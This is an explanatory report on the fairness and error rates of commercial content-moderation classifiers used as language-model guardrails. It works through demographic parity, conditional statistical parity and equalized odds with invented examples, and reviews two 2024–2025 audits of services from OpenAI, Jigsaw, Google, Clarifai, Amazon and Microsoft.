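# Fairness and Robustness of Commercial Content-Moderation Classifiers Used as Guardrails for Language Models

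## What moderation classifiers do and where language models use them

A moderation classifier is a model that takes a text and returns either scores for several kinds of harm or a single decision, safe or unsafe. Early customers included websites that received more comments than their staff could read. Developers of large language models now use the same products as guardrails, which screen what users type, what the model writes, or the text the model is trained on. Researchers study the fairness of these commercial products, meaning whether they flag texts connected with minority groups more often than other texts, or miss more of the abuse aimed at those groups. They also study robustness, meaning whether a classifier's decision stays the same when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

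A text can be connected with a group because a member wrote it, because it mentions the group, or because it uses a dialect that many of the group's members speak. The classifier normally receives only the text, with no record of who wrote it, so any effect on a group of writers has to come through what they write about and how they write it.

### From text to decision

Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works in the usual way for a moderation classifier. A developer's program sends it text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of seven categories, along with an overall toxicity score. In an example from AWS's *Trust and safety*, the text "You are so obtuse" scores 0.92 for insult, about 0.015 for sexual content, 0.009 for hate speech, and less than that for threats, harassment, profanity and graphic language. Its overall toxicity score is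 0.72.

The developer turns these scores into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score at or above which a text counts as unsafe. The sentence is flagged with a threshold of 0.5 on overall toxicity but passes with a threshold of 0.8. If the developer applies the 0.8 threshold to the insult score instead, the sentence is flagged. Two companies using the same classifier can therefore treat the writer of the same sentence differently.

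Some services return a decision alongside the scores. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a true-or-false field for the whole text and another for each category, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator returns a field that shows whether human review is recommended, based on the service's internal thresholds. Microsoft's *Text moderation concepts* advises customers to consider whether to use that field or set their own thresholds.

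The rule for combining categories can matter as much as the threshold. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial services, and for three of them they counted a text as unsafe if any category scored 0.5 or more. This rule is sensible when every category names a kind of abuse, but the 16 categories in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* include Health, Finance, Politics, Legal, and Religion & Belief, which are only topics. A leaflet about diabetes could therefore count as unsafe. Achara and Chhabra found that Google's service labelled a much larger share of comments unsafe than the other three did, and they suggest its broad list of categories as a reason.

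A score is the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category, so a high score doesn't mean the harm is severe. In Google Cloud's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second more violent. A developer who raises the threshold to let mild cases through may therefore let some severe ones through as well.

Developers who use a classifier must also decide what to do with flagged text. OpenAI suggests filtering it, sending it to a human reviewer, or acting against accounts that repeatedly submit such material. It advises against using the scores to block text automatically.

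### Two kinds of error

A classifier can go wrong by flagging a harmless text, which is a false positive, or by passing a harmful one, which is a false negative. Suppose that people have already judged 1,000 messages, found 200 of them harmful, and then run all 1,000 through a classifier. (The counts are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 150 | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
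| Harmless | 40 (false positives) | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 texts, 200 of which are harmful. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all texts that it flags, rightly or wrongly, here 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Raising the threshold never increases the number of false positives and never reduces the number of false negatives. Lowering it does the reverse.

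The effect of a 5% false positive rate depends on how much of the text is harmful. In the table, 40 of the 190 flags are mistakes, or about one in five. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 15 harmful messages and flag 49 harmless ones, so about three in four flags would be mistakes. The second case is probably closer to what happens when most users are asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

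*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) calls a high false positive rate over-moderation and a high false negative rate under-moderation. Over-moderation restricts what people can say, while under-moderation leaves the targets of abuse unprotected. A group can suffer both at once if a classifier flags its members' harmless talk about themselves and passes veiled insults against them. Both rates also depend on the people who labeled the messages harmful or harmless. If those people misread a dialect or a joke, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

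### The services and their state in December 2026

Achara and Chhabra tested services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google Cloud and Clarifai. Hartmann and colleagues tested the same OpenAI, Jigsaw and Google Cloud services, along with Amazon's and Microsoft's. Several of the six products audited have closed or are closing.

| Service | What it scores | Type of model | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
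| OpenAI Moderation API | 13 categories under the headings harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Built on GPT-4o | Running |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw) | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit language | Transformer (see below) | Closes 31 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language, text moderation | 16 categories, some of them topics | PaLM 2 in the 2025 audit | Running |
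| Clarifai English text moderation | Toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | BERT-based | Withdrawn from public use |
| Amazon Comprehend, toxicity detection | Seven categories and overall toxicity | Not stated | Running |
| Azure Content Moderator (Microsoft) | Sexually explicit, sexually suggestive and offensive language, plus a list of profane terms | Trained classifier, type not stated | Running, retires 15 March 2027 |

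OpenAI has run its Moderation API since 2022 and replaced the model behind it in September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the new model, which accepts images as well as text and is based on GPT-4o, then one of the company's main language models. The older text-moderation models, including the version that Achara and Chhabra tested, went offline on 27 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still presents the 2024 model as the one behind the service, which is free to use.

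Perspective API will shut down in less than a month. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes it, attributes the decision to lower demand for standalone tools of this kind and a change in its own mission in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers customers no direct help with moving to another service. Achara and Chhabra describe Perspective as based on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly adapt for classification. Jigsaw has also developed a newer generation of classifiers that processes text as characters instead of using a fixed vocabulary, partly because abusive users misspell words on purpose.

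Google Cloud's text moderation shows no sign of closing. The developer reference for it, Google Cloud's *Method*, was still up in August 2026.

Clarifai's status is the least clear. The English text classifier that the auditors tested was a BERT-based model that Clarifai fine-tuned on comments from a public competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, according to Clarifai's *moderation-english-text-classification*. Clarifai's *Decommissioning Legacy Models* scheduled the classifier for withdrawal from public use on 31 December 2025. In May 2026, Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026) announced that the company's core team was joining the cloud provider Nebius, which would license Clarifai's technology for running models. The announcement gives no date for a shutdown of the platform. Raidová's *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* (2026) gives 17 July 2026 as the shutdown date for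 all services, but Raidová is head of marketing at a competitor, and her account of what Nebius acquired is broader than Clarifai's own.

AWS (2026) set 30 April as the date from which new customers could no longer use Amazon Comprehend's classifier for judging whether a prompt to a language model is safe. Existing customers keep access, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* does not alter toxicity detection, which is a separate classifier. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety, which grades harms by severity, but will keep the old service running until 15 March 2027.

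### Where a language model meets a classifier

The most obvious use of a moderation classifier is to check the user's prompt. A developer sends the prompt to the classifier before the language model sees it, and blocks it if the score is too high. AWS's prompt classifier counts requests for financial, medical, legal or political advice as unsafe. In AWS's own example, a request for advice on which stocks to buy gets an "unsafe" score of 0.63. A bank might want to block that request, but a forum moderator would find nothing in it to remove.

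Classifiers can also check the model's answer. OpenAI now lets a developer request moderation scores along with the generated text, and returns separate scores for the input and the output. These scores don't block anything by themselves. OpenAI notes that the language model generates its answer as normal, and that the developer has to check the scores before showing the answer. If the answer streams to the user, the scores arrive only once it is complete, by which time the user may have read it. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag, since it may discuss the harmful thing the model declines to help with.

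Developers also use classifiers to screen the examples with which they fine-tune a model, that is, train an existing model further for some purpose. Achara and Chhabra give this as one of the two main uses of such classifiers, and note that OpenAI required customers to use its Moderation API before fine-tuning GPT models. Under OpenAI's timetable, even active customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Developers can also filter pretraining data, the much larger body of mostly web text from which a model first learns, by scoring each document and dropping those above a threshold. A false positive at this stage removes an acceptable text from the data the model learns from.

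Researchers also use classifiers to measure how toxic a language model is, by running the model's output through a classifier and reporting the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective as widely used for this, so its errors can affect both products and published comparisons of language models.

### Why a comment filter became a guardrail

Perspective's original users were people in online discussions. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists feedback to commenters, help for moderators and filters for readers as uses for Perspective's scores. But the classifier takes a string of text, which can also be a prompt or a chatbot's reply. A company could therefore add a guardrail with a few lines of code, often for free, without collecting or labelling any data.

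Vendors have marketed these classifiers for both user-written and machine-generated content. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend launches new trust and safety features* (2023) announced toxicity detection for "user and machine generated content." In 2024, OpenAI listed both social media platforms and generative AI companies as customers. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* traces the company's newer filter to Azure Content Moderator and to the company's experience moderating places such as Xbox forums.

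The categories that moderation classifiers detect only partly match what a language model's guardrails need to catch. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave a conversation. A polite request for instructions on building a weapon is none of these things, while swearing at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet formula is at least one of them. OpenAI's 2024 model partly addressed this mismatch by adding two categories for advice on wrongdoing, which OpenAI illustrates with the phrase "how to shoplift". Perspective's main attributes include no equivalent to these categories.

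### Fixed categories and written policies

All six services are fixed-category classifiers. The vendor decided what "hate" or "insult" covers, people labelled examples accordingly, and the model learned from the labels. A customer can move the threshold or ignore a category, but can't change what the category means.

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a guardrail. Some guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take a written policy describing what is forbidden, along with the text to judge, and answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability the model assigns to that word can serve as a score, so the developer can still set a threshold. The written policy gives developers more control than they have with Perspective, which doesn't accept one. For example, if a guard model flags people for using a slur about themselves, the developer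 can add a sentence to the policy that permits this use.

The developer still needs to test whether the guard model follows the sentence. The model was also trained on labelled examples, usually under a default list of harms, and it may keep applying that list when the developer supplies a different one. A classifier built on a large language model can't necessarily accept a written policy either. OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o, but every developer who calls it gets the same 13 categories.

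## Equal flag rates: demographic parity and conditional statistical parity

The simplest way to check a moderation classifier for unequal treatment is to run it on texts connected with two groups and compare the flag rates. The auditor needs only the classifier's decisions and a record of which group each text is connected with. Nobody has to judge whether the texts are harmful, which saves work but also means that a classifier can pass the check while getting most of its decisions wrong.

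Researchers mostly call equal flag rates demographic parity or statistical parity. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, also lists the names independence, group fairness and disparate impact.

### The formulas and an example

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the classifier flags a text, and let G be the group the text is connected with. For two groups, A and B:

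demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) |

Here P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the classifier flags a text connected with group A. In an audit, this is A's flag rate. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 comments for each group, and the classifier flags 120 of A's and 200 of B's. The flag rates are 0.12 and 0.20, so the gap is 0.08.

That gap might be justified, perhaps because B's comments contain more hostility and a classifier that looks for hostility should flag more of them. Conditional statistical parity allows for this by comparing only texts that share the factor thought to justify flagging. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates the idea with courts deciding which defendants to detain. Statistical parity requires the courts to detain the same proportion of each racial group, while conditional statistical parity requires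 this only among defendants who are alike on some "legitimate" risk factor, such as the number of prior convictions.

If L is the factor and ℓ is one of its values:

conditional statistical parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | L = ℓ, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | L = ℓ, G = B) |

Now suppose the auditor sorts the same 2,000 comments into negative ones and the rest.

| | Flagged for group A | Flagged for group B | Gap |
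|---|---|---|---|
| Negative comments | 90 of 300 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 0 |
| Other comments | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 0.007 |
| All comments | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.08 |

The classifier flags 30% of negative comments in each group, so the conditional gap for these comments is 0. Nearly all of the overall gap arises because B has twice as many negative comments. If B had the same mix of comments as A, and the classifier kept flagging each kind of B's comments at its current rate, B's flag rate would be 12.5%, only half a percentage point above A's.

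Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Of the 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six showed a bias against men.

The auditor's choice of conditioning factor can determine the result of a conditional statistical parity test. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends the conditional measure when something other than group membership is legitimately relevant to the decision, but warns that the choice of factor is sensitive and can be gamed.

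Both gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show which group the classifier flags more, or how large the difference is relative to the flag rates. A classifier that flags 1% of A's comments and 9% of B's has a gap of 0.08, and so does one that flags 82% and 90%. But B's comments are nine times as likely as A's to be flagged by the first classifier, and only about 1.1 times as likely by the second.

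Some auditors use the ratio of the two rates instead, often together with the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under that rule, a hiring rate for one group below four-fifths of another group's rate can count as initial evidence of discrimination. In moderation, the rule gives contradictory answers depending on whether it is applied to the comments that get through or the comments that are flagged. In the example above, 80% of B's comments and 88% of A's get through, a ratio of 0.91, which satisfies the rule. The flag rates are 12% for A and 20% for B, a ratio of 0.6, which fails it. Fairlearn argues that the rule is not valid outside its original legal setting.

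### The 2025 audit

Achara and Chhabra applied both measures to moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google Cloud and Clarifai in a short paper for a computational linguistics conference in April 2025. They used 1,147 Reddit comments and subsets of a public Jigsaw dataset for gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. They compared the flag rates for minority groups with the rates for groups they designated as majorities. The paper also covers reworded texts and a higher threshold of 0.7.

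For the conditional measure, Achara and Chhabra used regard as the factor that might justify flagging. Regard is how favourably a text presents the group it is about. A separate classifier classified each comment by regard and put 67.3% in its negative class. For comparison, they included a classifier that flags at random.

The table gives OpenAI's gaps. The last column roughly estimates how many comments each group would need for a gap that large to arise by chance only one time in twenty, assuming a true flag rate of 25% for both groups.

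| Attribute | OpenAI's gap | Comments needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.132 | About 85 |
| Gender | 0.074 | About 265 |
| Ethnicity | 0.051 | About 555 |
| Disability | 0.033 | About 1,325 |

OpenAI's flag rates for sexual orientation differed by about 13 percentage points, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance in any reasonably large sample. Chance could much more easily explain the disability gap. On the same assumptions, a test on 1,147 Reddit comments split evenly between two groups could reliably detect only gaps above about 5 percentage points.

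OpenAI's gaps also shifted when comments carried two of these attributes at once. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues pointed out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. For example, a classifier could flag 20% of comments about women and 20% of comments about men, but 30% of those about Black women and 10% of those about white women. An audit of gender alone would miss this gap. Confirming such shifts requires larger samples than confirming single-attribute gaps, because narrower groups contain fewer comments and making more comparisons turns up more gaps by chance.

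Google's gaps were close to zero, so on this measure the service with the highest flag rate looks very fair.

### What the Jigsaw labels record

In their abstract, Achara and Chhabra ask whether classifiers unfairly flag "content belonging to users from minority groups". The Jigsaw dataset can't show this, because its identity labels describe the people a comment mentions, not the person who wrote it.

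*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains how Jigsaw made the labels. Crowd workers read each comment and answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. They could pick up references that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". But the labels record who is mentioned in a comment, not who wrote it, so a Christian's complaint about Muslims would get the Muslim label, and a Muslim's comment would get no religious label unless it referred to religion.

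TensorFlow, the machine-learning software project that distributes a copy of the dataset, also describes the labels as "identity mentions" in its documentation. The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting tool that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Achara and Chhabra mistakenly describe them as Wikipedia comments. The archive has no user IDs, so an auditor can't learn about a comment's author by linking it to an account.

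The number of comments in each group also suggests that the labels describe the people mentioned in a comment, not the person who wrote it. Borkan and colleagues count 10,997 comments labelled homosexual and 1,291 labelled heterosexual. If the labels described authors, gay people would have written more than eight times as many of these comments as straight people, on ordinary news sites. More likely, people seldom mention heterosexuality.

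Like Achara and Chhabra, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) treats the labels as showing that commenters disclosed their own identity. It uses about 448,000 of the same comments.

The crowd workers also didn't record dialect. A comment in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, would get no identity label unless it also mentioned a group. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), which reviews bias tests for language models, concludes that they generally can't address bias against speakers of marginalised language varieties, as opposed to bias against the direct targets of a text.

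The disability labels are physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, psychiatric disability or mental illness, and other disability, with no label for people without a disability. The labels therefore can't be used to measure a gap between comments about disabled people and comments about non-disabled people, as the gender labels can for women and men. They only allow comparisons between comments about different disabilities, or between comments that mention disability and comments that don't.

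### Who gains and who loses from a flag

The meaning of a gap in flag rates depends on whether comments are grouped by who wrote them or by whom they mention. If a classifier flags comments by gay people more often, gay people are harmed because they lose more of their own speech. If it flags comments that mention gay people more often, they may or may not be harmed. The same gap could come from removing insults aimed at gay people, which is what moderation is for, or from removing harmless comments such as a gay couple's wedding announcement.

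The Jigsaw data suggest that a good classifier should have some gap in flag rates between groups. Crowd workers rated the comments for toxicity, and Borkan and colleagues report the share rated toxic for several groups.

| Group mentioned | Share rated toxic | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual people | 28.38% | 10,997 |
| Heterosexual people | 22.77% | 1,291 |
| Transgender people | 21.29% | 2,499 |
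| Men | 15.03% | 44,484 |
| Women | 13.68% | 53,429 |
| Whole dataset, with or without a group | 8.00% | 1,804,875 |

A classifier that agreed with the crowd workers about every comment would have a demographic parity gap of 0.056 between comments mentioning gay people and comments mentioning straight people. It could close the gap only by making mistakes, either letting through toxic comments about gay people or flagging harmless comments about straight people.

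OpenAI's gap of 0.132 for sexual orientation is more than twice the 0.056 difference in toxicity between these two groups. If the audited comments resemble the full dataset, and OpenAI's gap compares the same two groups, differences in toxicity account for less than half of the gap. The rest might come from the classifier reacting to words such as "gay", or from OpenAI's categories, which don't match the crowd workers' definition of toxicity.

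For gender, how large a gap seems depends heavily on which groups are compared. The crowd workers' ratings would produce a gap of about 0.014 between comments mentioning men and those mentioning women, but about 0.063 between comments mentioning men and those mentioning transgender people. OpenAI's gap of 0.074 would therefore look large if the groups were men and women, but unremarkable if they were men and transgender people.

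### Regard as a reason for flagging

Conditioning is supposed to deal with this problem. If comments about one group really are more hostile, the auditor can compare hostile comments about that group with hostile comments about other groups. This depends on how well the auditor can identify hostile comments, and this audit relies on a small and rather specialised classifier to do so.

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, which measures how a text presents a person, to study bias in text that language models generate. Regard was meant to be more specific than sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of a text. In one of the paper's examples, a person "was a pimp and her friend was happy". The sentence has positive sentiment but negative regard, because it presents the person badly despite its positive tone.

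To build a classifier, Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", and collected the continuations, keeping at most one sentence of each. They replaced the group's name with "XYZ" in 360 samples, so that it wouldn't influence the annotators, and had three people annotate each sample. They kept the 302 samples that the majority labeled positive, neutral or negative, and used 212 to train the classifier, 60 to develop it and 30 to test it.

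Their best classifier, based on BERT, had an accuracy of about 78% to 79%. The test set had only 30 sentences, so the classifier made six or seven mistakes, too few to estimate its error rate precisely. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in large language models, cites a test accuracy of 84% for a later version.

This classifier may have been adequate for its original purpose, but Achara and Chhabra used it on quite different text, news comments that can run to several sentences, mention several groups and quote somebody the writer disagrees with. The groups differ too. Sheng and colleagues' training sentences covered women and men, Black and white people, and gay and straight people. *BOLD* (2021), which introduced a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, reported regard only for gender and two racial groups because the classifier's training had covered so few groups. None of the training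 sentences were about disability, so a conditional gap for disability depends on the classifier generalising to that subject.

The 67.3% figure is also a reason for doubt. For every group in the table above, crowd workers rated fewer than 30% of the comments toxic. If the audited comments were similar, most of those with "negative" regard weren't toxic. A comment can present a group unfavourably without being rude enough to count as toxic, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it makes negative regard a poor justification for a flag. An auditor who compares negative comments is comparing a mixture of abuse, criticism, bad news and probably some misread sympathy.

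*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) warns that both the regard classifier and human judgements of regard may be biased. These biases could add noise, and they could also cancel out the bias the auditor is looking for.

In the invented example, the regard classifier called 600 of B's comments negative. Suppose 300 of those were harmless, and it misread them because they mentioned group B. Suppose also that the moderation classifier flagged 90 of the harmless comments and 90 of the 300 that really were negative. The auditor still finds 180 flags among 600 "negative" comments, and a conditional gap of 0.

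With the regard labels corrected, the results look like this:

| | Flagged for group A | Flagged for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative comments | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0 |
| Other comments | 30 of 700 (4.3%) | 110 of 700 (15.7%) | 0.114 |

The moderation classifier is more than three times as likely to flag an ordinary comment about B as an ordinary comment about A. The auditor missed this because the regard classifier made the same kind of mistake and put the wrongly flagged comments in the negative class. This can happen with two unrelated classifiers if they have learned the same association between a group and hostility, which is quite possible if both were trained on ordinary web text.

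A better check would compare the classifier's judgements of regard with people's on a sample of the audited comments, separately for each group. Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because the problem arises when the classifier's error rate is higher for one group.

### How a bad classifier gets a gap of zero

Achara and Chhabra's random baseline shows the weakness of both measures, which is that a classifier can satisfy them while ignoring the text. Suppose it flags each comment with probability 0.3. It flags about 30% of A's comments and 30% of B's, so its demographic parity gap is 0 apart from chance variation. The same is true of its conditional gap, whatever factor the auditor picks, because random decisions don't depend on regard or any other factor. A classifier that flags everything or nothing has gaps of exactly 0.

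This is possible because neither formula contains the true label, meaning whether the text is harmful. Fairlearn's documentation repeats an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Similarly, a moderation classifier could flag the 200 worst comments about group A and 200 harmless comments about group B. Its demographic parity gap would be 0, even though it missed every attack on B.

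Google's result is a less extreme case, because the audit counted high scores for topics as flags. Google Cloud describes these topics as ones that "may be considered sensitive". Its Health category includes support groups, Religion & Belief includes churches, and War & Conflict includes discussion of military services. A comment about a church that runs a support group for veterans might get a high score in all three categories even if it contained no hostile words.

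A rule that flags a comment when any of 16 categories applies can easily produce a high flag rate. If each category flagged 10% of comments, independently of the others, the rule would flag 81% of them. The real categories overlap, so the actual figure would differ, but combining them would still raise the flag rate.

High flag rates also limit how large the gap between groups can be. Suppose the categories for real harms, such as insults and hate, flag 10% of the comments about A and 23% of the comments about B, a gap of 0.13. Suppose the topic categories then flag 80% of the remaining comments about each group, since people on news sites mostly discuss topics such as politics, law and health. The total flag rates rise to 82% and 84.6%, and the gap falls to 0.026, although the gap in the categories for real harms is still 0.13.

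The audit's near-zero gaps can't show whether Google's harm categories are biased. A developer who uses the service as a guardrail would probably switch off Finance and Legal, so a more informative test would compare flag rates using only categories such as Toxic, Derogatory, Insult and Violent. To find out how many of Google's flags were mistakes, an auditor would also need its false positive rate, which requires labels.

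### The case for comparing flag rates

Demographic parity is still worth measuring, mainly because error rates don't count mistakes that the classifier shares with the people who labelled the texts. *Machine learning fairness notions* considers statistical parity suitable when a flawed or biased measurement makes the true label untrustworthy, which may well be the case for toxicity labels. An auditor who compares flag rates will at least see whether the classifier flags one group's comments more often, and can then investigate why.

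Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, examine when a difference of this kind is unfair. They separate the quality a decision-maker cares about from the evidence available for it. In hiring, the quality might be sales skill and the evidence a CV. Groups can differ in the evidence because the measurement is biased, or because they differ in the quality itself, perhaps because of unjust conditions such as worse schools. They use two counterexamples to argue that there are exceptions to the intuitive rule that parity is required when, and only when, biased measurement or injustice explains the difference.

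The natural rule also seems to fail for moderation of comments about a group. People attack gay people online more than they attack straight people, and that is unjust. Under the rule, this injustice would be a reason to equalise flag rates, but equalising them could leave more of the attacks online. The argument for parity is stronger when G refers to the author, because a flag then takes something away from a member of the group. It is stronger still when there is reason to think the labels are biased against that group's way of writing.

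Parity can also reveal indirect discrimination, because it compares only flag rates, regardless of how the classifier produces them. A vendor can truthfully say that a text-only classifier doesn't use race or sexuality, even if it responds to topics, names or spellings that correlate with them. Dwork and colleagues generally consider statistical parity an inadequate definition of fairness, but they grant that it neutralises such proxies.

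Unequal flag rates can be a burden even when many of the flags are defensible. If a company drops flagged documents from a language model's training data, the flag rate for a group is the share of text about that group that the model never learns from. If a forum holds flagged posts for review, people discussing the more heavily flagged group wait longer to join a conversation. A company can measure these effects on all its own traffic without paying anyone to judge whether each text is harmful.

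Comparing flag rates still requires knowing which group each text is connected with, and this can involve judgement too. The Jigsaw labels, for instance, are fractions. A value of 0.6 for "Muslim" means that 60% of the people who labelled the comment thought it mentioned Muslims, and an auditor has to decide whether that is enough. Comments that only half of the labellers connect with a group are likely to be allusive, so a high cut-off excludes much of the veiled abuse along with the passing references.

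OpenAI's gap of 0.132 is therefore worth investigating, and so is Google's high flag rate. For OpenAI, the next step would be to have several people, including gay people, judge which of the flagged comments that mention gay people are harmful. If most are abuse, the gap mainly reflects what people write about gay people on news sites, but if many are ordinary remarks, the classifier is at fault.

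## Equal error rates: who is wrongly flagged and who is left unprotected

To find out which flags are mistakes, an auditor needs texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. The auditor can then calculate the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that both error rates should be the same for every group, a requirement they called equalized odds. Let Y = 1 mean that a text is harmful and Y = 0 that it is harmless. As before, Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier flags the text, and G is the group. Equalized odds requires:

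P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 0, the equation requires equal false positive rates across groups. When y = 1, it requires the classifier to catch the same share of harmful texts in each group, so the false negative rates are also equal.

A classifier that never made a mistake would satisfy equalized odds but could still fail demographic parity, as the crowd workers' toxicity ratings showed. The same can happen with an imperfect classifier. Suppose that 10% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's are harmful, and that in both groups a classifier catches 80% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it flags 12.5% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's.

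| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| All texts flagged | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly and has a demographic parity gap of 0.075. If p is the share of a group's texts that are harmful, and both groups have the same error rates, the gap is:

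demographic parity gap = | p(A) − p(B) | × | 1 − FNR − FPR |

When a classifier has equal error rates across two groups, the difference between the shares of their texts it flags is zero only if the groups have the same share of harmful texts, or if the classifier is useless because it flags harmful and harmless texts equally often.

Making the flag rates equal would mean treating one group worse. If the classifier lowered B's flag rate to 12.5% while flagging the same 40 harmless texts, it would catch only 85 of the 200 harmful texts about B, missing 57.5% of them instead of 20%. If it raised A's flag rate to 20% without catching more harmful texts, it would flag 120 harmless texts about A instead of 45.

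Equalized odds doesn't make flags equally reliable for both groups, though. In the example, 36% of the flags on text about A are mistakes, compared with 20% for B, because a smaller share of the text about A is harmful. Equalized odds also doesn't require the classifier to be accurate, since one that flags texts at random satisfies both it and demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who deserve the favourable outcome. In moderation, these could be either writers of harmless texts, who deserve to have them published, or targets of abuse, who deserve to have it removed. Protecting the writers calls for equal false positive rates, while protecting the targets calls for equal false negative rates.

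### Five services on four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues measured both error rates for five commercial services in the first of their three experiments. They ran it in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. They used four public datasets:

- Civil Comments, the news-site comments that Jigsaw had crowd workers label, averaging 48 words each.
- HateXplain, a set of short posts written by people, with mostly explicit hate speech.
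- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which concentrates on stereotypes and implicit hate speech, meaning speech that demeans a group without slurs, profanity or explicit threats.
- ToxiGen, a set of sentences written by a language model, many of which demean a group in polite language.

For each service, they chose the categories that best matched a dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. They also balanced the datasets so that about half the texts were harmful, both overall and for each of eight groups. When groups have equal shares of harmful text, equalized odds and equal flag rates no longer conflict, and any gap in flag rates must come from differences in error rates. The groups are again those a text mentions or targets, not those its author belongs to.

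| Service | Civil Comments (FPR / FNR) | HateXplain (FPR / FNR) | SBIC (FPR / FNR) | ToxiGen (FPR / FNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% (probably a misprint) |
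| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The error rates vary about as much between datasets as between services. Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed at least a third of the harmful sentences in ToxiGen. Microsoft's service often made both kinds of error, flagging 61% of HateXplain's harmless posts and missing 64% of ToxiGen's harmful sentences. A forum using it could block many coarse but harmless posts while still publishing politely worded bigotry.

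### Google's false positives and Perspective's misses

In the audit of flag rates, Google's service had demographic parity gaps close to zero, but it flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments. If 8% of comments were toxic, as in the full Civil Comments dataset, a service with these error rates would flag about 62% of all comments, and nearly nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes.

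High error rates can make the flag-rate gap smaller. Suppose a classifier had the same error rates for comments mentioning gay people (28.4% toxic) and comments mentioning straight people (22.8% toxic). With Google's Civil Comments error rates, the formula above gives a demographic parity gap of 0.022, and with Amazon's it gives 0.047. Amazon's service would look about twice as unfair despite making far fewer mistakes, because it responds more strongly to a real difference in how often people abuse the two groups.

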